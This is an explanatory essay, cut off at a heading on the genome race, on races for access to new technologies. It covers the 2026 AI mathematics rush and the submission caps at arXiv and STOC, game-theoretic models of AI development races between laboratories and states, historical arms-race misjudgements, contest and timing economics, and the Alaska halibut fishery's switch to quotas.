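# Races for access to newly opened technologies, and how institutions can order them

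## What an access race is and what can be done about one

An access race is a contest to be first to use something that has just become reachable, where much of the reward comes from being early. It may be a race for land, a fishing ground, a band of radio frequencies, deep-seabed minerals or a new technology. Such races often do good because competitors find and build things sooner. They can also waste effort, damage what the competitors are after, or endanger people who took no part. Governments, clubs of users and international authorities have tried to order these races by setting dates of entry, selling or sharing out rights, and requiring permission.

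The rush in 2026 to settle open problems in mathematics with artificial intelligence (AI) is a compact example of an access race. Within a few months, rivals had competed, some people had lost out and rules had emerged, mostly in public.

### The mathematics rush of 2026

An open problem is a precisely stated question that nobody has answered. Mathematicians keep lists of them, including a well-known online list, run by Thomas Bloom, of questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that 111 problems on that list changed from "open" to "solved" in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, some because somebody had found or checked an older solution.

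On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. It counted 63 percent as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to its model. Each result took an average of three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, an employee of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with help from Anthropic's internal Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks this conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers as arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

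AI also made papers easier to write, but the number of people who check them did not grow. Researchers in many fields post their work on arXiv, a free online repository, before any journal has reviewed it. Volunteer moderators look over each submission before it is posted. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), the notice that announced arXiv's response, reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. arXiv also received almost 9,000 support tickets in September 2026.

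From 1 October arXiv allowed each submitter two new papers per calendar month, with at most three active at any time. Boboris called the cap a stopgap while arXiv improved its moderation tools and worked out what to expect of authors who use AI. The cap followed several narrower measures. Moderators had limited heavy submitters at their own discretion, as Gault (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media. arXiv had also stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science, begun requiring an existing author to endorse each newcomer, and announced one-year bans for people who submitted careless AI-written work. Submissions still rose, reaching another record of 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

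The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading annual conference in theoretical computer science, had about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. Its committee wrote in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI had made it much easier to produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. For the 2027 conference, the committee limited each author to five submissions, ended anonymous submission and made all submitted papers public. It also required a 20-to-30-minute video for every paper, in which at least one author appears on screen and explains the work. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk, and the *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

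The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers, or perhaps many more without new rules. After the 2 November deadline, the public list of STOC submissions had 1,665. Reviewers may have fewer to consider, because videos were due two weeks later and a paper without one counts as withdrawn.

### The parts of an access race

The same seven parts recur in races over very different things.

| Part | What it is | In the mathematics rush |
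|---|---|---|
| Opening | The change that brings something within reach | AI models able to settle research problems |
| Prize | What the first to arrive gains over those who come later, such as ownership, profit, credit or power | Credit for the theorem and, for an AI company, public evidence of its model's ability |
| Rivals | Those trying to be early | AI companies, mathematicians who use AI, newcomers to the field |
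| Loss | What the race costs the rivals or anyone else | Rushed write-ups, overworked moderators, delayed papers |
| Ordering body | Any institution that decides who may use the new thing, when and on what terms | arXiv and the STOC committee |
| Rule | The terms that the ordering body sets | Two papers a month; five papers and a video |
| Result | What happens once the rule is in force | 42,152 papers in October; 1,665 on the STOC list |

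arXiv and STOC, the ordering bodies in this case, controlled only part of the race. They decide whose papers reach readers through their own channels, but not who may work on an open problem, who may use a powerful model, or who gets credit for a proof. Their rules could therefore ease the pressure on moderators and reviewers without changing the opening or the prize.

Credit in mathematics works much like first possession, the very old rule that whoever first takes or uses an unowned thing owns it. Under this rule, a fisher owns a fish on catching it, and a settler in the American land runs could claim a plot by reaching it first. Nobody owns a theorem, and anyone may use one that is public, but credit goes to whoever proves it first. A theorem once proved stays proved, as djbinder observes, so a second team with the same result finds the question already closed. First possession usually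 applies when no institution has chosen another rule, which is why an opening so often starts a race.

### Why a limit per person need not limit the total

The total number of papers is the number of submitters multiplied by the average number of papers per submitter. A cap per person limits only the average. Suppose that in one month 20,000 people send one paper each and 500 people send six each, for a total of 23,000. A cap of two would remove 2,000 papers. If 2,000 newcomers then sent one paper each, the total would return to 23,000 without anyone breaking the rule. If everyone sent two papers, 21,076 submitters would be enough to reach arXiv's October record.

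The people who submit the most papers may not have to cut back either. arXiv's limit applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so telescoper (2026), who writes the astronomy blog *In the Dark*, expected large collaborations to get round it by having different co-authors submit papers. For example, three co-authors of six papers could submit two each.

STOC closed that route, since its call for papers counts every listed author towards the limit of five. For 2027, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, limited each author to 20 papers, and people who had never published at a major conference in the field to one. These limits don't restrict the number of newcomers, and according to the STOC committee, ICLR received 60,000 submissions, up from 20,000 the year before.

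Unlike a rule that counts papers, STOC's video requirement adds some hours of work to every paper, including an author's first. Somebody who does not understand a proof will find it hard to make the video. Most of the burden falls on authors, because reviewers need not watch. The earlier STOC call for papers also required authors to post every submission on arXiv, which would have passed some of the surge in submissions on to arXiv's moderators. According to the committee's later explanation, the organisers post the papers themselves.

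This does not prove that arXiv's cap failed. Submissions grew by 4.4 percent in October, compared with an average of a little under 3 percent a month over the two years before the cap, but one month is a short trial and nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the cap. ArXiv was also concerned about more than the total. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told Gault that a relatively small proportion of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. A cap could correct that even if the total kept rising. Judging whether the cap worked would require data on how moderators now spend their hours and how long an ordinary paper waits, which the monthly totals don't include.

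The cap also has drawbacks. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the policy, points out that rejected submissions also count toward the limit. Her larger objection is that arXiv has limited the monthly flow of science to what its volunteers have time to handle, when researchers with AI tools can now get from one result to the next in days.

### Three kinds of loss

One loss is wasted or premature effort. Rivals duplicate each other's work, or act before they are ready, because they could lose the prize by waiting. Economists call it rent dissipation when rivals' efforts to get there first use up the prize's value. Within four days of its October release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. That is only weak evidence of haste, since Leech and colleagues regard repairs as normal in research mathematics.

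A more serious complaint came from 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They published a declaration on 11 September, a week after AI had settled one of the field's biggest problems (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*). According to Liu (刘, 2026), who summarised the text for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the medallists object that AI companies use open problems to benchmark their models and rush to announce some solutions. They say this leaves too little time to write a proper paper, draw out the new methods or cite earlier work, and leads to disputes over credit and plagiarism. The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week (Proofs and Prompts, *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"*, 2026). That number is good evidence that the worry is widespread among mathematicians,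 but it does not measure the harm.

Another kind of loss, crowding or depletion, occurs when too many users draw on something limited. Crowding eases when some of them leave. The moderators' time can be crowded in this way, and Dietterich said that people who submitted sound papers could wait days or weeks because of other people's poor ones. Depletion lasts longer, as when a fleet catches so many fish that the stock cannot recover.

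Whether AI is depleting mathematics depends on what open problems are for. The medallists hold that a problem is chiefly a means to understanding. Teachers set problems to develop the abilities that research requires, and students who can look up the answers may miss that training. On this view, a fast supply of true-or-false verdicts uses up something valuable. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts that ideas of what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, have changed before, and that communities of mathematicians can interpret a machine's proofs as they have interpreted very long human ones. According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom hoped that modern methods would clear the obscure questions from the Erdős list and leave a core of interesting, difficult ones, in which case a shorter list is a gain. Counting solved problems cannot settle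 this disagreement, and *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from August, had already found that AI was increasing the volume of mathematical work but that the value of the additions was hard to quantify.

The remaining kind of loss is shared hazard, a danger that one racer's speed creates for all racers and for bystanders. The mathematics rush had little of it, since a faulty proof misleads the people who build on it but rarely injures anyone. But if a company shortens the safety tests on a new kind of reactor, it takes the profit if all goes well, while an accident would harm its neighbours and could shut down its careful competitors too. Wasted effort falls mostly on those who chose to race, but shared hazard can fall on people who never had a chance at the prize, which gives them a claim to be heard about the rules.

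### The race to build AI

The contest over theorems is accompanied by another, to build the AI models that prove them. An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on its parameters, a very large set of numbers that a computer adjusts during training on data. A frontier model matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. AI laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are organisations that develop such models. They need compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models.

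A laboratory that keeps its model's parameters private can offer the model as an online service and later refuse or withdraw access. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. Once others have copied the parameters, the developer has no practical way to take them back.

AI is the largest current access race because a lead in building models brings advantages in science, software, business and war at the same time. Companies and governments are pursuing that lead, and a serious failure by any of them could harm people who have no part in the race.

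### Kinds of remedy

Remedies for access races fall into three broad groups. The racers can agree among themselves to slow down, divide the prize or leave certain things alone. A public authority can require a licence to proceed, and refuse or withdraw it if a racer does not meet stated conditions. Whether or not the racers slow down, governments and others can also protect the people the race puts at risk, for instance by warning them, strengthening their defences or compensating them.

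## Finding out whether there is a race, and of what kind

An ordering body has to know what kind of race it faces before choosing a remedy, because a rule that works in one race may do nothing in another. Four questions help identify the kind of race, and they work best in the order below.

1. Does the first to arrive take most of the prize? With credit for a theorem, it does. But a factory that switched from steam to electricity some years after its competitors could still enjoy most of the benefit. Where latecomers do nearly as well, waiting is cheap.
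2. Does one party's lead reduce what the others gain? A fish in one boat's net is missing from everyone else's. A country whose economy grows faster than its neighbour's, on the other hand, may become a better customer.
3. Does speed harm anyone else? If rivals risk only their own money, a government may do best to leave them alone. Shared hazard gives outsiders a reason to step in.
4. Do the supposed rivals really intend to win? It is easy to mistake a capable rival for an eager one, and a party that makes this mistake can end up racing against nobody.

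The last question is the hardest to answer, because the answer depends on other people's plans, which they may hide, exaggerate or change.

### Two races that need different remedies

Even when all four answers are yes, rivals may face different choices. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, represents such choices in payoff tables. In the tables below, A and B each decide whether to pause or race. The first number in each cell is the result's value to A, and the second is its value to B.

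In a prisoner's dilemma, racing pays whatever the other party does, although both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use these numbers for two states competing to build very powerful AI:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is one point better for A either way, so A would race even if B made a completely reliable promise to pause. B reasons in the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pausing.

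A penalty can make pausing the better choice. Suppose an authority takes two points from anyone who races. Racing is then worth 2 instead of 4 against a rival who pauses, and −1 instead of 1 against a rival who races, so pausing is better in both cases. Any penalty above one point is enough if racers expect the authority to impose it. Rivals who meet repeatedly can sometimes do without an authority, because each can punish the other for racing by racing in the next round.

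In a trust dilemma, each party prefers a joint pause to winning alone. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone.

| Trust dilemma | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A's best choice depends on *q*, the probability that B pauses. Pausing gives A 4 points if B pauses and nothing if B races, an average of 4*q*. Racing gives A 3 points if B pauses and 1 point if B races, an average of 1 + 2*q*. A should therefore pause when 4*q* > 1 + 2*q*, that is, when B is more than 50 percent likely to pause (*q* > 1/2).

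A and B each mainly need assurance, meaning good reason to believe that the other will pause. Inspections or shared data can provide it without changing any number in the table. Once each is confident that the other will pause, neither gains by cheating.

The 50 percent threshold depends on the payoffs. If pausing alone left A with -8 points instead of 0, A should pause only if B were more than 90 percent likely to pause. If a joint race were worth 0.5 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to about 33 percent. The assurance a party needs therefore rises with its fear of being left behind and falls with its fear of the race itself.

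### Rivals who were absent or far behind

Twice in the mid-twentieth century, the United States raced against an opponent that was barely competing. Some officials had good evidence of this both times, but the evidence had little effect.

The project to build an atomic bomb began largely from fear that Germany would build one first. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in late 1938. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the American project, assumed that Germany was making a full effort unless he had positive proof that it was not. British intelligence officers concluded in early 1944 that Germany had no large programme. In late November, after Allied troops took Strasbourg, an American scientific mission under the physicist Samuel Goudsmit found the papers of a leading German nuclear physicist there and concluded from them that Germany had no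 bomb and was not close to having one.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had come to the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team, left at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had given up trying to build a bomb. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds before the bombing of Hiroshima. His colleagues carried on and tested a bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The United States used two against Japan in August.

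Rotblat later said that many of the others stayed because they wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, some because they hoped the bomb would shorten the war with Japan, and a few because they worried about their careers. He also recalled Groves remarking, as early as March 1944, that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. The project had acquired other purposes, so the news about Germany no longer affected the main reasons for continuing. Few people had heard the news anyway, and Rotblat had agreed not to discuss his reasons for leaving with his colleagues.

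The "missile gap" was a supposed Soviet lead in long-range nuclear missiles, and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in the presidential election of 1960. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, official American estimates allowed for several hundred Soviet missiles by the early 1960s. American U-2 spy planes had found no large deployment by May 1960, when Soviet forces shot one down and the flights over the Soviet Union ended. But the planes had photographed only part of the country, so the missiles might have been elsewhere. Satellite photographs became available from August 1960, and by September 1961 American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers. The true figure was probably about four, and the United States was well ahead.

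Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, and the White House promptly distanced itself from the remark. The administration expanded its missile programmes that spring, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The best evidence had been secret during the campaign, when it could have mattered most to voters. Analysts had also estimated what Soviet factories could build rather than what Soviet leaders had decided to build. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged high estimates by boasting of mass production, and the US Air Force and its contractors had an interest in them.

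A German bomb in 1942 and a large Soviet missile force in 1958 would both have been hard to rule out, and preparing for either was defensible. The mistake was not requiring anyone with authority to reconsider each programme when better evidence arrived.

### What the AI companies say they would do

Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) summarises a Davos session on 20 January 2026 in which the heads of two AI laboratories discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said a slightly slower pace might be good, so that society could get the change right, but that it would take coordination. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AGI sooner than Hassabis but said he would prefer the longer timeline.

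The moderator pointed out that Amodei could just slow down. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei replied that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to reach. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could work it out.

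Asked on another panel that week whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined, Hassabis answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. The newsletter called the executives' position a prisoner's dilemma because each would prefer to slow down but none would do it alone.

That description fits a trust dilemma equally well. In both games, a party races if it expects its rival to race. The games differ in whether it would still race once the rival had reliably paused. Hassabis's answer to that question suggests a trust dilemma, but only weakly, because someone in a prisoner's dilemma also gains when rivals pause and so has good reason to say the same thing.

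A step that makes one's own cheating easier to detect is better evidence. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) committed Anthropic in September to giving outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of employees, so that they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments. He now favoured pacing, or limiting how fast the most advanced capabilities develop, without halting model training.

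Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed with Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI development should slow down (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the details needed refining but that the "direction is correct" (Hindustan Times, *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, concluded that the four biggest laboratories had endorsed slower development. A company gives up very little by agreeing in public, and each can still win customers by releasing a better model first. But if the four mean what they say, the main obstacle is that each needs assurance that the others will slow down too, and outside evaluators are a sensible way to provide it.

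### Must one country win?

The dispute over states is harder. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for an American victory in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. He expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task, to bring a decisive economic and military advantage. He thinks China could still build it first, and that "the free world's very survival" would depend on the result.

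Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, identify four assumptions behind the case for it. These are that very powerful AI is feasible soon, that a state that controls it while its competitors do not will be able to dominate them, that a nation's security therefore depends on which state gets it first, and that some other state is already racing or probably will. If all four hold, a state that comes second could permanently lose its independence.

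Aschenbrenner also argues that a comfortable lead would make AI safer. A country two years ahead could use some of that time to be careful at the most dangerous stage, but a two-month lead would be too short for this. Others add that safety researchers learn most from the most capable models, so a general slowdown would delay their work too.

The case for racing does not require certainty about China's plans. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, illustrate this with an example that goes against their own conclusion. Suppose American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if the United States builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If they consider both outcomes equally disastrous, building is the safer choice. In this example, an agreement would make holding back safer if it brought the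 chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent.

Katzke and Futerman accept the premise that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, and argue that this makes a race self-defeating. If spies can steal the leader's work, the lead disappears. If they can't, a nuclear-armed rival that expects permanent subordination has reason to attack the leader's data centres before the project is finished. A system able to overwhelm every army would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of, and a race leaves little time to learn how to control it. Even if all went well, the few people in charge of the system would have overwhelming power over their own country, which would threaten the democracy the race was meant to protect. Informed and rational governments would therefore prefer joint restraint to winning, and would face a trust dilemma.

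Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Even if AI could be reliably controlled, some dangers would remain, such as a government misusing an obedient system or a war to stop a rival from completing one.

To allow for these dangers, they reduced the value of a joint race in their table from 2 to 1. The resulting table, the first one above, is still a prisoner's dilemma, so the dangers alone don't establish their conclusion that racing is in nobody's interest. That conclusion also depends on their claim that one state's choice affects the other's. A state that starts racing gives its rival a reason to follow, while deterrence and offers of cooperation may hold the rival back. They are unsure what a state should do if it is certain that its opponent will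 race.

Much of the disagreement is about whether racing against a rival who has paused is better than a joint pause. Suppose a joint pause, which preserves the present situation, has a value of zero, winning alone has a value of *W*, and a disaster has a value of −*D*. If *p* is the chance that the winner's AI causes the disaster, racing against a paused rival is worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD* on average. This is worse than a joint pause when *p* is greater than *W*/(*W* + *D*). If a disaster would be four times as bad as winning would be good, that threshold is 20 percent.

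A leader who puts the danger at 5 percent would then want to race even if the rival had paused, while one who puts it at 30 percent would want to pause too. This comparison does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to China, although the worse that loss would be, the more assurance a cautious leader would need that China will pause. Whether states face a trust dilemma therefore depends on how dangerous their leaders believe AI to be. In September, according to The Times of Israel, President Trump attributed exaggerated concerns about AI to "very negative forces". A government that thinks the danger is small and the benefits are large may even prefer a joint race to a joint pause, and assurance that its rival will pause would then not persuade it to stop.

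How much the winner would gain is also in doubt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a state might dominate rivals many generations of AI behind, but not rivals one generation behind that could steal or imitate its models. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a marginal lead in AI would become military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

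The best answer to this doubt is that AI now helps build its successors. Amodei wrote that this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, and such a feedback loop could turn a small lead into a large one. That strengthens the case for winning, but the loop also strengthens the case against racing, because it would leave less time to notice and correct a dangerous fault.

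### What the United States and China are pursuing

Official American language about AI is competitive. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. But a state can want the best AI industry without putting everything into superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman found in late 2024 that most American policy aimed at a general technological lead, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum did not think in 2025 that a race to AGI had begun.

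China's aims are mixed too. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims mainly to spread AI through the economy and sets a target of more than 70 percent adoption in key areas by 2027. A month later, the head of Alibaba, one of the country's largest technology companies, said its ultimate goal was superintelligence. The plan is evidence against an all-out state race, but it is weaker than it looks, because a government can promote everyday uses in public and support more ambitious work in private.

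Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, sees a competition whose key goal is AGI or superintelligence. It reports that China's AI investment was set to reach $98 billion in 2025, while private investment in the United States reached $110 billion. These sums show that both countries have the means to compete, but they do not separate spending on superintelligence from spending on ordinary products. American analysts missed a similar distinction when they counted what Soviet factories could build.

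Chatham House also considers enforceable limits politically impossible for both countries at present, because the United States does not want to constrain its industry by treaty and China cannot accept outside access to confidential models and training. Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about verification because the largest data centres are hard to hide, though they concede that more efficient training could change that.

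Recent diplomacy is compatible with either view. Amodei's September essay proposed coordination with China but also asked Washington to keep powerful chips from it. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry attacked the essay. The ministry's response does not show how China would treat an equal freeze, because nobody had offered one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) credits the White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline offers modest assurance, and two governments can want one while they compete hard.

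In the same November essay, Amodei called a pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. By December he would support one if it included a verifiable global freeze that covered China, according to Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026). EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reported that he doubted such a halt would last and preferred measures such as national regulation and controls on chip exports. Amodei runs a company and cannot make that conditional offer for the United States. If a government made it, its rival's response would help show whether the rival wanted a joint pause, since a state that truly preferred one would have reason to accept inspection.

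## Estimating what a race wastes and what it yields

Even a real race may be worth having, so before interfering, an institution needs to estimate what the rivals use up in trying to be first and what everyone gains from the earlier result. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón separates contests that produce nothing for society, such as a fight over who gets a monopoly, from useful ones such as research and development. He writes that a government concerned with the general welfare would stop many fights over monopolies but might subsidise research.

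### How much the rivals spend

The economist Gordon Tullock described a contest that works like a raffle. Each rival buys tickets, one ticket wins the prize, and nobody gets a refund. A rival's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. Lobbying, lawsuits and some patent races roughly follow this pattern.

Suppose *n* equal rivals compete for a prize worth *V* to whichever of them wins. They care only about their average profit, they choose their spending at the same time, and the spending does not make the prize any bigger. If one rival spends *x* and the others together spend *Y*, its expected profit is

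*V* × *x*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*.

The rival should keep spending until one more dollar adds only one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)² = 1. Equal rivals spend equal amounts, so *Y* = (*n* − 1)*x* and *x* + *Y* = *nx*. Substituting these into the equation gives *x* = (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*² for each rival and (*n* − 1)*V*/*n* for all of them together. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no rival can do better by changing only its own spending.

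| Rivals for a prize of 100 | Each spends | All spend | Each one's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

The result depends on how strongly spending determines the winner. Corchón also gives a more general formula that raises each rival's spending to a power. If the power is one half, luck matters more and five rivals together spend only 40. If the power is above 1, spending is more decisive. According to a lemma in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021), five rivals expect no profit at a power of 1.25, and two rivals expect none at a power of 2.

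Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2*, showed that in every Nash equilibrium rivals together spend, on average, no more than the prize is worth. But people in laboratory contests spend significantly more than the equilibrium amount, a finding that Sheremeta (2013) traces back to experiments in 1989. One possible reason is overconfidence. Sekeris (2025), in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*, found that it always draws in more entrants and can push total spending above the value of the prize, although very overconfident rivals may spend less because they think a small effort will be enough.

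An assessor should also be careful about applying the percentage wasted in a race for a small prize to a race for a large one. In Tullock's basic contest, two rivals waste half the prize whatever its size. In the model in *Success functions in large contests* (2024), each further unit of effort costs more than the last, and the wasted share grows with the prize and can exceed 100 percent.

In a long race, unlike a raffle, rivals can see who is ahead. Deng, Fu and colleagues studied races with many stages in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026). In a tug-of-war, an early lead discourages the rival who is behind, and the leader can then ease off too, so total spending stays well below the value of the prize however long the contest might last. But if the winner needs a long run of consecutive victories, one defeat wipes out a lead. Both rivals then keep trying, and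 together they may spend almost as much as the prize is worth. Deng and colleagues expect similarly high spending in contests over emerging technologies, where changing conditions keep overturning leads.

Secrecy can also keep a race going. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a firm that is behind has no reason to compete if it cannot catch up. A detection lag, the delay before rivals learn of a firm's action, gives it a chance to overtake unnoticed. Competition falls towards zero as the lag does.

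### How early they start

Rivals can also waste a prize by claiming it too soon, even if only one of them ever pays for the project. The economist Yoram Barzel worked this out for inventions in *Optimal Timing of Innovations* (1968). Haddock's *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* applies the argument to a plot of frontier land. A farmer's money and labour earn 200 a year in the settled East. On an unclaimed western plot they would earn 200 in a certain year and ten more each year after that, because the population there is growing.

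That year is the right time to move. But whoever holds the plot by then will enjoy the growing surplus forever, so somebody will move a year early, accepting 190 for that year, to claim it first. Somebody else will then move two years early, and so on. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the first settler arrives ten years early, and the losses in those ten years exactly cancel the later surplus.

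In the general version, a project costs *K* once, whenever somebody builds it, and then yields a benefit every year forever. The yearly benefit on offer, *b*, grows at a rate *g* whether or not anyone has built the project. The interest rate *r* is higher than *g*, and the owner collects the whole benefit.

Waiting another year saves the interest on the cost, *rK*, but gives up that year's benefit, *b*. An owner without rivals should therefore wait while *b* is below *rK* and build when *b* reaches *rK*.

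With rivals, a builder who waits may lose the project. A benefit that starts at *b* and grows for ever is worth *b*/(*r* − *g*) at the start, so building is profitable once this exceeds *K*. If many equal rivals could build, each tries to start just before the others until no profit is left. The project therefore starts when *b* = (*r* − *g*)*K*.

Suppose *K* = 100, the first-year benefit is 1, interest is 5 percent and growth is 3 percent. The best time to start is when the annual benefit reaches 5, which takes ln(5)/0.03, or about 54 years. In a race, somebody builds when it reaches 2, after ln(2)/0.03, or about 23 years. A project started in year 54 is worth 250 at that time and costs 100, and the surplus of 150 is worth about 10 today. A project started in year 23 is worth 100 and costs 100, leaving no surplus.

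Real rivals are seldom equal, and their differences reduce the waste. Lueck and Miceli, in *Property Law*, note that the builder with the lowest cost needs to move only just before the builder with the next lowest cost would. If the second rival's cost in this example were 150, it would enter around year 37, so the first could wait almost until then and keep a surplus worth about 8 today. If the second rival's cost were 250 or more, nothing would be wasted. The waste returns if rivals can cheaply copy whatever gave the first its advantage. Lueck (1995) found that the law tends to award ownership at the stage when claimants differ most, which limits this kind of racing.

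### A fishery open for two or three days

Lueck and Miceli distinguish a race to own a whole resource, which wastes effort but leaves the resource unharmed, from a race to capture pieces of it, which can ruin the resource. The Alaska halibut fishery was a race for pieces that wasted effort even though the stock survived.

Halibut are large flatfish that boats catch on long lines of baited hooks. A joint commission of the United States and Canada limited each year's catch, and managers closed the season when the fleet was about to reach the limit. Off Alaska, almost anyone with a boat could enter the fishery. As more and faster boats entered, the fleet reached the limit sooner and managers shortened the season, which made speed even more valuable. The season lasted for months in the early 1970s, but by the early 1990s the main grounds opened for only two or three days a year, usually for 24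 hours at a time.

Extra boats only changed who caught the fish, because the limit fixed the total catch. Haddock describes more generally how, when the total is fixed, people put additional resources into reaching it before their competitors.

Crews worked without sleep and went out on opening day whatever the weather, since staying in port could cost them most of a year's halibut income. They set more hooks than they could haul back, and the lines they left behind went on killing fish. Boats came in with crowded holds and fish in poor condition. Processing plants received nearly a year's supply in a few days and froze most of it, so shoppers rarely saw fresh halibut from Alaska.

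In 1995 the US government introduced individual fishing quotas. Each quota entitled its holder to a percentage of the annual catch limit. Holders could catch their share at any time in a season of about eight months, or sell their quota with some restrictions. Nobody could gain a larger share by fishing faster. The number of boats fell from roughly 3,400 in 1994 to about 2,000 in 1995, and kept falling. Coast Guard search-and-rescue cases in the fishery roughly halved in the first year. More of the catch reached shops fresh and sold at a higher price.

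Quota soon sold for several dollars per pound of yearly catch. Under the old rules, the right to join the race had little value, so it was cheap. The price of quota is therefore a rough measure of the value the race had been using up. But it overstates the saving from ending the race, because part of that value came from income other people lost.

The government had given the quota free to people who owned or leased boats that landed halibut between 1988 and 1990, in proportion to their past catches. Crews got no quota, and there were fewer jobs as the number of boats fell. Processors who had paid for freezing plants to handle the rush lost business and bargaining power once skippers could choose when to land. Young fishers had to buy quota to enter the fishery. Many quota holders in small coastal villages sold it to people elsewhere, and in 2004 the government began allowing village organisations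 to buy quota, partly to reverse this.

### What racing adds when the winner keeps only part

A halibut caught in March is worth no more to the public than one caught in June, so the public gains nothing from the rush to catch it earlier. Rushing to invent something can benefit the public, because customers, imitators and later researchers all gain from an invention, and the inventor usually collects only part of its value.

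This changes the timing calculation considerably. Suppose the owner of the project in Barzel's model keeps 40 percent of the benefit and the rest goes to the public. Racing rivals now build when 0.4*b*/(*r* − *g*) = *K*. With the same numbers as before, this happens at *b* = 5, around year 54, which is the best date for society as a whole. The winner makes no profit, and the public gets the whole surplus.

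An owner without rivals would wait until its 40 percent share reached 5, which takes about 84 years. In this case, protecting the owner from competition would delay the project by 30 years. If the owner could keep less than 40 percent, the project would start too late even with a race. The winner's share of the benefit is therefore one of the most useful things to find out about a race.

### The human genome race

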